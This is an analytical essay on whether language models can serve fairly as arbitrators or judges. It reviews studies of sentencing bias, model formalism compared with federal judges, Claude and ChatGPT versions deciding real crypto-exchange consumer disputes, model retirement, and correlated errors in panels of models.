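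There is stronger evidence that some biases came from outside court records. Chinese judgments do not normally mention anyone's sexual orientation, yet Phi 4 gave gay and bisexual defendants sentences about 4 percent longer than heterosexual ones, and Llama 3.1 8B gave them sentences 4 to 5 percent longer. Judgments don't describe the judge's savings either, but LFM 7B cut sentences by about 40 percent when the judge had none. The models could have picked up attitudes to sexual orientation from general writing, so this is compatible with premise 1. But a developer who cleaned up every past judgment or award could still end up with a biased model.

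The 40 percent cut is harder to link to a human pattern. It may be an arbitrary reaction to a strange line in the file. Several other models moved the opposite way.

### Accuracy and bias

Models with smaller errors tended to show more biases (p = 0.004). Hu and colleagues suggest that a model becomes both more accurate and more biased as it learns the patterns in real court sentences. If so, the finding would support premise 1 but create a serious problem for defenders of AI arbitrators, because a model that imitated human decisions better would also be more prejudiced.

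The correlation depends heavily on LFM 40B, which had both the largest errors and the fewest biases. Without that model, the p-value rises to about 0.14. Of the two most accurate models, Phi 4 had 39 biased results, the most of any model, while the small DeepSeek R1 had 22, below the average.

Noise could produce the same correlation. The researchers counted only effects that stood out from random variation, and an erratic model makes large errors while its randomness also makes its biases harder to detect. At temperature 1, which makes answers more random, Phi 4 changed its sentence in 77 percent of files instead of 17 percent. Its biased results fell from 39 to 12, although nobody had corrected the model. Its average bias may have shrunk somewhat, but much of it had probably just become harder to detect. An arbitration provider could make a biased model look fairer by raising its temperature,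 unless the auditor ran each file many times and averaged the answers.

The link between accuracy and bias is plausible but weakly supported. A proper test would need to measure the size of each bias rather than count how many are statistically significant, and to include many more than 15 models.

### Newer models and longer reasoning

The models date from January 2024 to January 2025, and most are small. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026), a survey, calls JudiFair the first large-scale benchmark of its kind but notes that it covers only Chinese law. JudiFair is also limited to criminal sentencing, where the law allows a wide range of sentences. No human judges decided the altered files, so the benchmark can't show whether people would have done better. In this sample, newer models were no less biased than older ones, but a one-year span is weak evidence about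 the models of late 2026.

No published study seems to have rerun JudiFair on current models. The nearest substitute is *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026), which gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, 697 scenarios about two people who differ only in traits such as race or sex. The models answered each scenario twice, once predicting what was likely to happen and once deciding what should happen. In the criminal justice scenarios, the models' decisions almost always treated the two people equally, but most models predicted that the person from the disadvantaged group would fare worse.

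This is encouraging, because it suggests that a model need not act on every bias it has absorbed. These models had evidently learned about unequal treatment, and could describe it without repeating it. But the test was much easier than JudiFair. Both people appeared in the same question with identical records, which made it obvious that they differed only in race or sex. A sentencing judge sees one defendant at a time, and the models in JudiFair were also given one at a time. When the instructions required a single winner, as in hiring, all six models favoured the person listed first.

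Another limit of JudiFair is that its instructions forbade explanations, and only one of its models, the small DeepSeek R1, was built to reason step by step. Reasoning might help, since a model that writes out its grounds may be less likely to rely on sex or race when neither is among them. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (Pan, Daly and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three medium-sized open models, including the same DeepSeek R1. The models gave yes-or-no predictions about income, loan default and reoffending, with reasoning switched on or off, and the researchers checked whether changing a person's sex or race flipped the answer.

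Reasoning removed 620 flips and added 3,508. On the COMPAS records, changing the person's race changed the models' prediction in 1.4 percent of cases without reasoning and 7.7 percent with it. With reasoning, the models were also much more confident in the answers that flipped.

By Hu and colleagues' definitions, though, this is inconsistency and not necessarily bias. The gap between groups moved only slightly, and it shrank about as often as it grew, so many of the flips must have cancelled out. A small change at the start of a long chain of reasoning can lead to a very different conclusion, which would also fit DeepSeek R1's 55 percent inconsistency in JudiFair. The inconsistency still matters to a defendant whose sentence depends on it. These models are well behind the best of 2026, and stronger ones may reason more consistently.

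### Simulated jurors with assigned politics

Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, studied American juries by having 20 much more recent models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases. Each case had two alternative defendants, one close to a stereotype and one who defied it, and each defendant appeared both with and without a courtroom statement. Twelve jurors, with politics ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, decided each version. Wu scores each verdict from 0 for not guilty to 15 for the gravest crime. The paper reports 432,000 decisions, fewer than the 480,000 the full design would give.

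Conservative jurors were harsher than liberal ones, and jurors were generally more lenient toward defendants whose background suited their politics. Wu notes that studies of human jurors have found similar patterns.

Most of this probably comes from the roles the models had to play. One sample profile describes a liberal law firm assistant who attended Black Lives Matter protests and is "likely to emphasize defendant rights". A model that acquits more often after reading this is following its instructions. GPT-5.4 wrote the profiles, the cases and the defendants, and also scored whether each defendant would appeal to conservatives or liberals, although experts checked much of its work. The match with human juries may therefore show only that GPT-5.4 can reproduce how conservatives and liberals are supposed to judge people. Since every juror had a profile, the results can't show how the models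 would lean without one.

Personas explain much less of the variation in how the models responded to defendants' statements, because all 20 models played the same jurors. The statement left the verdict unchanged in 68 to 86 percent of decisions, depending on the model. On average, it made Gemini 3 Flash more lenient by 0.55 points and Qwen3 harsher by 0.59, and 15 of the 20 models became harsher. Some simulated jurors treated remorse as an admission of guilt. These differences presumably come from the models themselves. Such effects are not universal, since a GPT model deciding appeals in *Judge AI* (2026) was not affected by whether the defendant seemed sympathetic.

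Assigned roles may also account for part of the JudiFair results. The researchers told each model that it was a judge, and some versions of the case file then described the presiding judge as poor, gay or a Communist Party member. The model could easily have read this as describing the character it was playing. The judge's traits, though irrelevant to the crime, were among the facts that changed sentences most consistently. An arbitration provider that tells its model to decide like a veteran of the building trade could introduce a bias in the same way, and the provider would be responsible because the bias would come from its instructions rather than the training data.

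## GPT models and federal judges on the same cases

The Chinese sentencing experiment did not test human judges alongside the models. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, have twice compared GPT models with American federal judges, using case papers that other researchers had already given to the judges. Their experiments varied how sympathetic a party seemed and what the law required, to see which of the two affected the decision. They did not test for bias by race or sex.

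### A war crimes appeal

The first comparison, *Judge AI*, uses an appeal based on the prosecution of Momčilo Perišić, who headed the Yugoslav army's general staff during the country's civil war. An international tribunal convicted Perišić of aiding crimes against Muslim civilians by supporting the Bosnian Serb army. Its appeals chamber overturned the conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he specifically directed this support towards the crimes.

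In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 federal judges a version of this appeal, varying the precedent and the defendant. Half of the judges received an earlier decision holding that prosecutors need not prove specific direction, which favoured upholding the conviction. The other half received one holding that they must, which favoured reversing it. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. Remorse might matter to sentencing, but it has no bearing on whether the crime requires specific direction.

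The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the rates at which they upheld the conviction differed by 45 percent between the two defendants, with Horvat's upheld less often. Law professors had predicted in a survey that the precedent would matter more than the defendant.

Only 15 or 16 judges saw each defendant. If the 45 percent is a difference in percentage points, it comes to about seven judges, with a margin of error of roughly 35 points either way. With so few judges, the study could also have missed a moderate effect of precedent. But Spamann later led a larger study, *Judges in the Lab* (2021), in which 299 judges from seven countries decided a similar appeal. The effect of precedent was again barely detectable, and the researchers estimated that it was smaller than the effect of irrelevant facts about the defendant. It is less clear what exactly the American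 judges reacted to, since Horvat and Vuković differed in nationality as well as remorse.

In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) gave the same appeal to 91 students from elite American law schools. Unlike the judges' decisions, the students' depended strongly on the precedent and not on the defendant. GPT-4o behaved like the students, as did most of the other models that Posner and Saran tried. Mousicos (2025), writing for the technology site Tech.co, reports that the students followed precedent 85 percent of the time and GPT-4o more than 90 percent. Mousicos also writes that sympathy swayed the judges 65 percent of the time, which can't be right as worded, because each judge saw only one defendant and nobody knows which of them would have decided differently for the other.

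### Failed attempts to make GPT-4o less strict

Legal scholars call the students' approach formalism, which means applying the rules whatever the consequences. Legal realists hold that in practice, policy, morality and personal reactions also shape judges' decisions.

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o judge like a legal realist. They explained the theory to it, asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. The abstract of the *Judge AI* working paper reports "no success". GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

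*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a blog post that Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited, suggests that the formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture. A few failed prompts are weak evidence for that, because post-training could have produced the same behaviour. If it did, a developer could change it.

### A car accident and two states' laws

One criticism of *Judge AI* was that an international war crimes appeal is nothing like a judge's normal work. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) therefore gave GPT-5 a much more ordinary dispute, one that Klerman and Spamann (2024) had already given to 61 federal judges for *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*.

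Beatrice Parker is severely injured in a car accident while her friend Gary Rodgers is driving. The court has put her pain and suffering and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska has no cap. Without the cap, Rodgers would personally pay about half of the $750,000. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

Which state's law applies depends on where the court sits. Wyoming courts follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened, while South Dakota courts follow a flexible standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann designed the case papers so that precedent and the source of the standard pointed to the state where both people live.

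| Court sits in | Accident in | Both people live in | Law that counts as correct | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas | $250,000 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska | $750,000 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska | $750,000 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas | $250,000 |

Each of these four situations came in two versions, one with a more sympathetic plaintiff and one with a more sympathetic defendant. The researchers changed details such as whether someone worked as a paramedic or dealt drugs. The judges had 50 minutes and were given both sides' arguments and the full text of every source those arguments cited.

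GPT-5 chose the correct law every time, and the judges did so 52 percent of the time. Neither favoured the more sympathetic party.

The judges' score of 52 percent shows that the applicable law had little influence on them as a group, but it doesn't show that they decided at random. Because the eight versions are balanced, a judge could expect to score 50 percent by flipping a coin, always applying the law of the accident state, always awarding the full $750,000, or always siding with the more sympathetic party.

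Some judges seem to have had other preferences. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) posted on the blog Conflict of Laws, Klerman and Spamann write that judges in the South Dakota versions tended to apply the accident-state rule anyway, and that judges somewhat favored the plaintiff under both states' law. In the 2021 version of their paper, they add that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require the cap.

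### When a departure from the law is an error

Both studies define an error as a departure from the law, which in practice means any answer other than the one in the table. That is reasonable for Wyoming, where the rule leaves almost nothing to decide. In South Dakota, judges have to weigh each state's connection to the case, and a judge who thought the place of the accident mattered most might have been using the discretion the standard gives. Posner and Saran accept this and don't treat every departure as lawless.

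An index summary of Klerman and Spamann's paper reports about 77 percent compliance in Wyoming and less than 50 percent in South Dakota. Judges may have used the freedom of the standard, or many of them may simply have preferred the law of the accident state, which is correct in Wyoming and wrong in South Dakota. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the two states differ both in how flexible their law is and in which state's law it selects. In their abstract, Klerman and Spamann describe the evidence that rules constrain judges more than standards do as weak at best.

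The judges in the laboratory also worked without an appeal court or a watching public, which normally give judges a reason to follow the law. Arbitrators usually work without either, so the experiment may be a better guide to arbitrators than to judges in open court, although nobody has run it on arbitrators.

GPT-5's perfect score also calls for caution, because its training data may have included descriptions of the study and of which facts the researchers considered irrelevant. Posner and Saran preferred experiments to published court cases partly because a model may have been trained on those cases, but the experiments were also public before OpenAI released the models. Still, Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 percent, and only older models without step-by-step reasoning did worse than the judges, by a small margin. It seems safe to conclude that current models can apply a stated rule to stated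 facts more reliably than these judges did. However, the experiment supplied the facts, and much of an arbitrator's work is establishing them.

### Law and justice in 50,000 decisions

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, studied the conflict between rules and fairness more broadly. In six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The participants read short scenarios and chose between following a rule and doing justice in the particular case.

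People balanced legal rules and justice. The models largely ignored justice when Katz and Zamir told them to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents influenced people but had little effect on the models.

Two prompts made the models somewhat less rigid, though still far more rigid than people. One asked them to consider sympathy for a litigant, and the other asked them to predict what a judge would decide instead of deciding themselves. Posner and Saran had tried similar prompts on GPT-4o without success, so the formalism is probably less fixed than their result suggested.

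The sharp switch between law and justice should concern anyone using a model as an arbitrator. A human arbitrator might extend a deadline in one case and enforce it in the next because the circumstances differ. With a model, one sentence in the provider's instructions could determine which approach it takes in every case, and the homeowner in the kitchen dispute might never see that sentence.

### Lower noise and its limits

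Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied far less than people's. This is generally a clear advantage, since a homeowner's award should not depend on which arbitrator was available.

However, a model's consistency depends on how hard the question is. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, built 500 questions from court decisions in which the judges disagreed about who should win. They asked each question 20 times. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers to 10.6 percent of the questions, and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4 percent.

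These figures partly reflect a strict test, because one dissenting answer out of 20 was enough to count as unstable. If a model gives the minority answer only 5 percent of the time, the chance of seeing it at least once in 20 attempts is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

So a model could fail this test on most questions while giving the same answer 19 times out of 20. The models are also old. But the result shows that low noise on a clear rule doesn't guarantee low noise in a close case, and parties tend to settle clear cases.

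Consistency can also hide disagreement that ought to be visible. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) uses the term *ambiguity collapse* for cases where a model reduces a contested meaning to a single answer. Suppose 100 homeowners have contracts with the same unclear clause, and 60% of competent arbitrators would read it in the homeowner's favour. If each homeowner gets a different arbitrator, about 60 win. If one model decides all the cases and always chooses the more popular reading, all 100 win. If only 40% of arbitrators favoured the homeowner's reading, the same model would rule against all 100.

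Treating all 100 cases alike is fairer in one sense. But if the model applies the worse reading, it does so in all 100, and there is no contrary award to cite. Courts deal with this through appeals, which arbitration mostly lacks.

### A human bias that the models did not copy

The war crimes appeal also tests premise 1, that models' biases come from human-made data. The judges showed a large bias towards the sympathetic defendant, but GPT-4o, which was trained on human writing, did not.

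The most likely reason is that judges do not put this bias in writing. Spamann and Klöhn found that the judges' written reasons discussed precedent, other legal points and policy, but did not mention the defendants' characteristics. A model that learns from judicial opinions is therefore trained on many cases in which judges appear to follow the law. Posner calls this the "official story" in a lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. *Judge AI* offers another explanation, that OpenAI built respect for the rule of law into the model. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, and both may be.

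Premise 1 holds only in a modified form. The model reflected how judges explain their decisions, and on this point their explanations were better than their decisions. This helps defenders of AI arbitrators because it provides the kind of evidence premise 3 needed, a direct comparison in which the model lacked a bias that the human deciders had. But it also makes "the bias only reflects human data" a weaker excuse in other cases. If a model can learn from the writing of biased people without picking up their bias, then a developer whose model is biased should have to explain why, and whether better training would have avoided it.

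The type of training data probably matters a great deal. The admissions program at St George's learned from the selectors' decisions and copied a prejudice that the selectors may never have written down. Similarly, a model trained to match the sums in past awards could reproduce sympathy or antipathy that the written reasons leave out.

The result also covers only one kind of bias in one kind of case. The models in the Chinese experiment reacted to irrelevant facts, including sex, when they had to choose a sentence from a wide range. In the appeal and the accident case, the law gave one of two answers, which left much less room for irrelevant facts to affect the outcome. The sympathetic details were also hard to miss. A model that ignores a party's drug dealing may still respond to something subtler, as the dialect experiments showed for models that were polite about race.

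### Who gains from strict rule-following

People whom judges dislike have the most to gain from a decision-maker that ignores who the parties are. A post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog hosted by Reason magazine, describes experiments in which judges answered the same legal question differently for different people. Judges were more likely to strike down a jail's policy of strip-searching new inmates when the plaintiff was a female student arrested at a protest than when he was a man arrested for a violent crime, even though they knew the ruling would apply to all inmates. They were also more willing to admit evidence of drug possession when the drug was heroin than when it was two marijuana cigarettes.

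The same is true of the war crimes appeal. It is hard to see why Horvat's later work for reconciliation should change what prosecutors had to prove, and Vuković was entitled to the same law. In the accident case, by contrast, a judge who gives a badly injured woman full compensation despite a cap is at least following a recognisable idea of justice, and might do the same for any plaintiff in that position. Critics of formalism would do better to defend departures that soften a rule than departures that favour a particular person.

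Strictness is not a bias if only the law should count, since the law is supposed to change the result. But if fairness should count too, ignoring it pushes results consistently towards whoever the rules favour. In the accident case, a strict judge would award $250,000 in half of the versions and $750,000 in the other half, an average of $500,000. A judge who always avoided the cap would average $750,000, so replacing that judge with the strict one would save defendants $250,000 per case on average.

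In arbitration, the rules that matter are often in a contract that one side wrote. Suppose the kitchen contract requires written notice of defects within 14 days. The homeowner phoned the builder about the leak on day 3 but did not send an email until day 20. A strict arbitrator might award the builder the full $40,000, while another might reduce the award because the builder already knew about the leak. Strictness could also hurt a builder who did extra work on a verbal agreement when the contract required a signed order. But the builder chose the form and has used it dozens of times, so its terms will probably favor the builder more often.

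The law has its own protections against harsh terms, and a model that follows the law should apply them too. Whether it does may depend on someone raising them. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the quality of the arguments could sway leading models on hard legal questions from real cases. Good arguments ought to persuade, and the researchers could not say how much of the effect came from legal content and how much from rhetoric. They did not compare the models with human experts either. But a model that ignores sympathy while responding to skilled advocacy would remove one possible advantage of a homeowner without a lawyer and keep one of the builder's. (Consumer claims raise a further problem, the burden of proof.)

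Predictability could help both sides. In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber imagines a country where a model decides every case and citizens can use it to find out in advance how it would rule. If an arbitration provider offered a similar service, the homeowner could check the effect of a late notice before paying a filing fee. A company with thousands of contracts could test different wordings to find the one that led to the most favourable rulings.

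### The case for human discretion

Posner does not think the models' adherence to rules justifies replacing judges. An early draft of *Judge AI*, which Norton and Rapoport (2025) quote in the ABI Journal, argued that the judges' apparent weakness "is actually a strength", because they can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. In the lecture, Posner pointed out that law students are formalists too and asked whether anyone would want them as judges.

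The comparison with students is less persuasive than it sounds. Most people would not want students as judges because students lack experience with witnesses, evidence and procedure. But experience could easily teach judges bad habits along with good ones, so what they do differently is not necessarily an improvement. The blog post about *Judge AI* suggested that models might be valuable where strict rules are desirable and emotion could cloud judgment. Posner and Saran added that they doubt there are many such cases, but the strip-search and heroin experiments suggest there are at least some.

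Posner also objects that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. That is a serious problem, but the 31 judges had it too. Their opinions discussed the law, and only a randomised experiment revealed the defendant's influence. Anyone with access to a model can run the same experiment on it.

Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, make a deeper objection to judges asking models what legal words mean. Their main example is a 2024 insurance case about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom suggested in that case that models might help find the ordinary meaning of such words, and supporters of the idea hope this would leave less room for judges' own preferences.

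Pruss and Allen reply that models have human biases too, and that deciding what a legal term covers always involves a value judgment. If a sign bans vehicles from a park, whether the ban covers an ambulance or a baby stroller depends partly on what harm the ban is meant to prevent. Counting how people use the word "vehicle" won't settle that question. Pruss and Allen argue that even if a model could predict public opinion accurately, its prediction would have no democratic authority to decide what the law is.

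*Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that GPT-5 with reasoning gave fairly stable answers about the ordinary meaning of words when the wording of the question changed, but those answers matched human judgments poorly.

The point about value judgments applies fully to arbitration, because someone has to decide what contract words such as "reasonable" and "substantially complete" require. The point about democratic authority applies much less, because arbitrators get their power from the parties' agreement, not from the public. That agreement may mean little when a homeowner has signed a standard form, but that is equally true when the arbitrator is human.

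Posner would still prefer a person to decide close cases: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." In a public court, that argument can lead to an appeal, a dissent or a new statute, but in arbitration it would usually end with the award. An arbitrator's discretion is therefore less valuable than a judge's, unless the arbitrator explains how they used it and someone can object.

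## Ninety-nine consumer disputes decided by three models

The studies of the war crimes appeal and the accident case compared models with judges, using papers that researchers had written. In 2026 Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean compared models with each other on real disputes. Their account, Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, describes how three models decided 99 complaints by customers of Lemon, a cryptocurrency exchange in Argentina. Human jurors had already decided the same cases.

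The jurors came from Kleros, an online platform that picks them at random from volunteers. All three authors have a stake in it. Ast founded and runs Kleros, George directs its research, and Dean sits on its supervisory board. Kleros sells its jurors' decisions to companies and advertises Lemon as a satisfied client. A business built on panels benefits from a finding that single models are unreliable and that panels would be better. But the authors' interests aren't entirely opposed to AI. In *Kleros and Decentralized Justice*, Ast (2024) listed some disputes as "better solved by AI", and Kleros has since opened a court for AI jurors.

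According to Kleros, a complaint reaches the jurors only after Lemon's customer service has rejected it and the customer has objected. Lemon promises to accept the result, but a customer who loses can still go to a small claims court, so the scheme binds customers less than ordinary arbitration does. CriptoTendencias reports that it mainly handles charges that customers don't recognise and claims of up to $100. Kleros had processed nearly 120 Lemon cases by the end of 2025, so the 99 are probably most of them.

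### Three wins, fourteen wins and five

Each model got the instructions and decision rules that the jurors had been given.

| Model | Customer wins | Lemon wins |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 94 |

The article doesn't state how often the jurors sided with the customer, only that Opus 4.7 came closer to their result than ChatGPT did. If that refers to the total number of decisions for the customer, the jurors found for at least nine customers, and possibly for many more than 14.

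The figure for Opus 4.8 comes from comparing it with Opus 4.7, which decided 14 of the 99 cases for the customer. The two versions agreed on 88 cases. Of the other 11, Opus 4.8 switched ten from the customer to Lemon and one from Lemon to the customer, which leaves 14 − 10 + 1 = 5 customer wins.

Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 agreed on 88 of 99 cases, mostly because both usually ruled for Lemon. If they had picked their 14 and 5 winning customers at random, they would still have agreed on about 81 cases. Only four of the 14 customers who won under Opus 4.7 also won under Opus 4.8.

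Some of these changes could be noise, but rerunning an unchanged model should move cases in both directions about equally often. The probability that 11 changes would split at least as unevenly as ten to one is then

$$\frac{2 \times (11 + 1)}{2^{11}} = \frac{24}{2048} \approx 1.2\%$$

The gap between ChatGPT and Opus 4.7 is also hard to explain by chance. The article doesn't report how many of ChatGPT's three winners also won under Opus 4.7, but the same calculation gives a probability of at most 1.3 percent whatever the overlap.

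Both calculations treat the cases as independent, although several may depend on the same point. The article also omits how many times each model decided each case. Repeated runs would have measured the noise directly. There is no easy substitute for them, because Claude models from 4.7 onwards reject changes to the temperature, the setting for randomness, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

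### A charge on a dormant card

Ast, George and Dean read the reasons the models gave in the cases that changed. They concluded that Opus 4.8 was stricter about the burden of proof, the rule that decides who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. It required customers to prove their claims with the documents they had submitted.

In one case, a customer disputed a payment of about $60 to an online processor, made with a Lemon card that had been dormant since 2022. Lemon produced no authentication evidence linking the customer to the payment. Opus 4.7 found a strong initial case of fraud and ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 agreed that Lemon's defence was weak, but held that the customer still had to prove the claim. It reasoned that a charge from a legitimate processor was more likely to reflect a data breach at another company than a proven failure by Lemon.

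Opus 4.8's reasoning is coherent if the burden of proof is on the customer. But a customer can do little to prove that they did not make a payment, while a card company can usually check its own records. Some laws assign the burden with this in mind. The US Electronic Fund Transfer Act, for example, requires a bank that wants to hold a consumer liable for a disputed transfer to show that the consumer authorised it. Both versions of Claude had the same instructions, so either the instructions left unclear who had the burden or one version misapplied them.

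The three authors say Opus 4.8 applied its logic in both directions, which is why one case moved towards the customer. That counts against simple favouritism towards companies. However, customers bring all the claims in this scheme, so a heavier burden on the claimant will nearly always help Lemon.

Opus 4.8 also read ambiguous contract terms in the company's favour, which is harder to defend. Many legal systems read an unclear term in a standard contract against the party that wrote it. Stricter rule-following of the kind GPT-5 showed in the accident case therefore doesn't explain the whole shift, because a judge who strictly followed that rule would have given customers the benefit of the doubt about Lemon's wording.

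### Why the win rates don't identify the biased model

Whether ChatGPT's three customer wins are too few depends on how well Lemon's staff had already sorted the complaints. Suppose 1,000 customers complain and 200 of them have good claims. If the staff pay 175 of the good claims and reject everything else, 25 of the 825 rejected customers, or 3 percent, deserve to win. If the staff pay only 70 of the good claims, 130 of the 930 rejected customers do, or 14 percent. ChatGPT's rate of customer wins would be correct in the first case and Opus 4.7's in the second. Nobody outside Lemon can tell which case is closer to Lemon's, and the customers who accept a rejection may have weaker or stronger claims than those who dispute it.

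Even a model with the right total could be giving the money to the wrong customers.

In each of the 11 cases where the decision changed, one version of Claude must be wrong, unless the case was so close that either answer was acceptable. If none were that close, at least one version made six or more mistakes in 99 decisions, but the experiment can't show which one.

The jurors' verdicts are a useful comparison, but they may not be correct. Kleros jurors can lose their stake by voting against the majority, which gives them a reason to guess how the others will vote. A better check would be to have several lawyers decide the 11 changed cases without seeing any of the earlier results. If they mostly agreed with Opus 4.7, the update introduced a bias against customers; if they mostly agreed with Opus 4.8, it corrected a bias in favour of customers. Reviewing 11 cases would cost very little compared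 with what a company could gain or lose from its choice of model.

### Choosing a model is choosing an arbitrator

Egan and colleagues found that brokerage firms had an advantage partly because they knew the arbitrators better than investors did. Models would make this kind of knowledge much easier to get. A company can't ask an arbitrator to re-decide its last thousand disputes, but it can run them through every model on the market. It could then name the most favourable model in its standard contract, leaving the customer with no list of names to strike from.

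On Lemon's cases, switching from Opus 4.7 to ChatGPT 5.5 would have cut customer wins from 14 to 3. At those rates, a company with 100,000 similar disputes a year, each worth $60, would save about $670,000. This complicates premise 2 of the training-data argument, which says that the model has no malice and nothing to gain. That would still be true of the model, but the company would gain from the switch and might have chosen the model for that reason.

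The results are also hard to trace to human data alone. All three models learned from human writing, presumably much of it the same, yet they ruled for 3, 14 and 5 of the same 99 customers. The two Claude versions, both from one company, differed by nine wins, almost as much as Opus 4.7 and ChatGPT did. Differences in how the developers built or trained the models probably account for much of this variation, though the experiment doesn't show which ones.

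### When the named model changes

A contract that names a model may outlast the model. Anthropic may retire Opus 4.7 as early as April 16, 2027 and Opus 4.8 as early as May 28, 2027. It promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, after which requests to that model fail. Claude Opus 4.1 lasted exactly a year, from August 2025 to August 2026, so a model named in a roofing contract could be retired before the new roof leaks.

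A clause could instead require the latest version, but then an update could change the outcome of every pending case at once. If 1,000 claims like Lemon's were waiting when a provider switched from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, the expected number of customer wins would fall from about 141 to 51. About 90 more customers would lose because the provider reached their files after the switch. A roster of human arbitrators also changes, but usually by a few people at a time.

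The sales material would not warn the parties. Anthropic introduced Opus 4.8 as an upgrade with better benchmark results at the same price, though it advises developers on its deprecation page to test their applications thoroughly on a new model before switching. An arbitration provider could follow that advice by running a few hundred old files through both versions, publishing the differences, and letting cases already filed finish under the old version.

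Retiring a model also makes its awards harder to contest. The homeowner in the kitchen dispute might want to rerun the file without the builder's history, but could not once the model was retired. Anthropic has committed to preserving the models and hopes to make old ones available again at some point, which would help if it happens in time to contest the award.

A single model also repeats its mistakes, as it would with the unclear clause in the 100 homeowners' contracts, whereas human arbitrators' mistakes vary. Repeated mistakes are easier to find and correct than scattered ones, but only someone who sees enough of the decisions can notice the pattern. In confidential arbitration, that is usually the provider or a company with many cases.

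### Whether a panel of models would help

Ast, George and Dean suggest lists of approved models, disclosure of the model and version used, and a way for parties to object. Their most ambitious proposal is to have several models, perhaps dozens, decide each case, since models cost far less than arbitrators. They compare this to ancient Athens, where hundreds of citizens chosen by lot judged cases. They also ask whether a large enough panel might cancel out individual biases and make objections unnecessary.

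The idea has a basis in a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters are each right more often than not, and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. Nine independent judges who are each right 70 percent of the time will produce a correct majority about 90 percent of the time. But if all nine make the same mistakes, the majority will be right no more often than a single judge.

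Real panels fall somewhere in between. Let ρ be the average correlation between two judges' errors, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always err together. A panel of *k* judges then carries about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging *k* independent votes divides the variance by *k*, but correlated errors multiply the result by 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ. As the panel grows, the number of effective judges approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.4, even a thousand models would be worth no more than 2.5 independent ones.

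That is close to what researchers find. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or neither. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model and about 94 percent for a simulated panel with independent errors. On two similar tests, the best single model beat the panel. More sophisticated vote-counting methods closed at most 11 percent of the gap with the simulated panel, even when Kohli supplied the correct answers.

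Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it appeared, because when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9 percent of the time. If the models' errors had been independent, a unanimous panel would almost never have been wrong.

The problem seems to persist in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. On one test, each model was right about 92 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Their majority was right 93.3 percent of the time, barely better than a single model. On a second test, about safety, the majority was right 68 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the average model.

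Buying models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent either. On the first test, leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied 71 models answering multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing among the wrong answers. These shared wrong answers were more common among more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

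Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 companies interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the companies ranked applicants independently, almost everyone would get at least one interview. When each company used a language model picked at random, around 20 percent of applicants got none. This suggests that a customer who lost under one model might gain little by appealing to another.

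None of these tasks is arbitration, and members of human panels don't vote independently either. In the experiment by Haggard and Mentschikoff, adding brokers to a panel of brokers would not have removed its preference for the broker. Kohli found that human panels were worth 4 to 5.8 independent votes, while nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5 on the same items. People had also supplied the answer key, which makes the human panels look better, but the gap is large.

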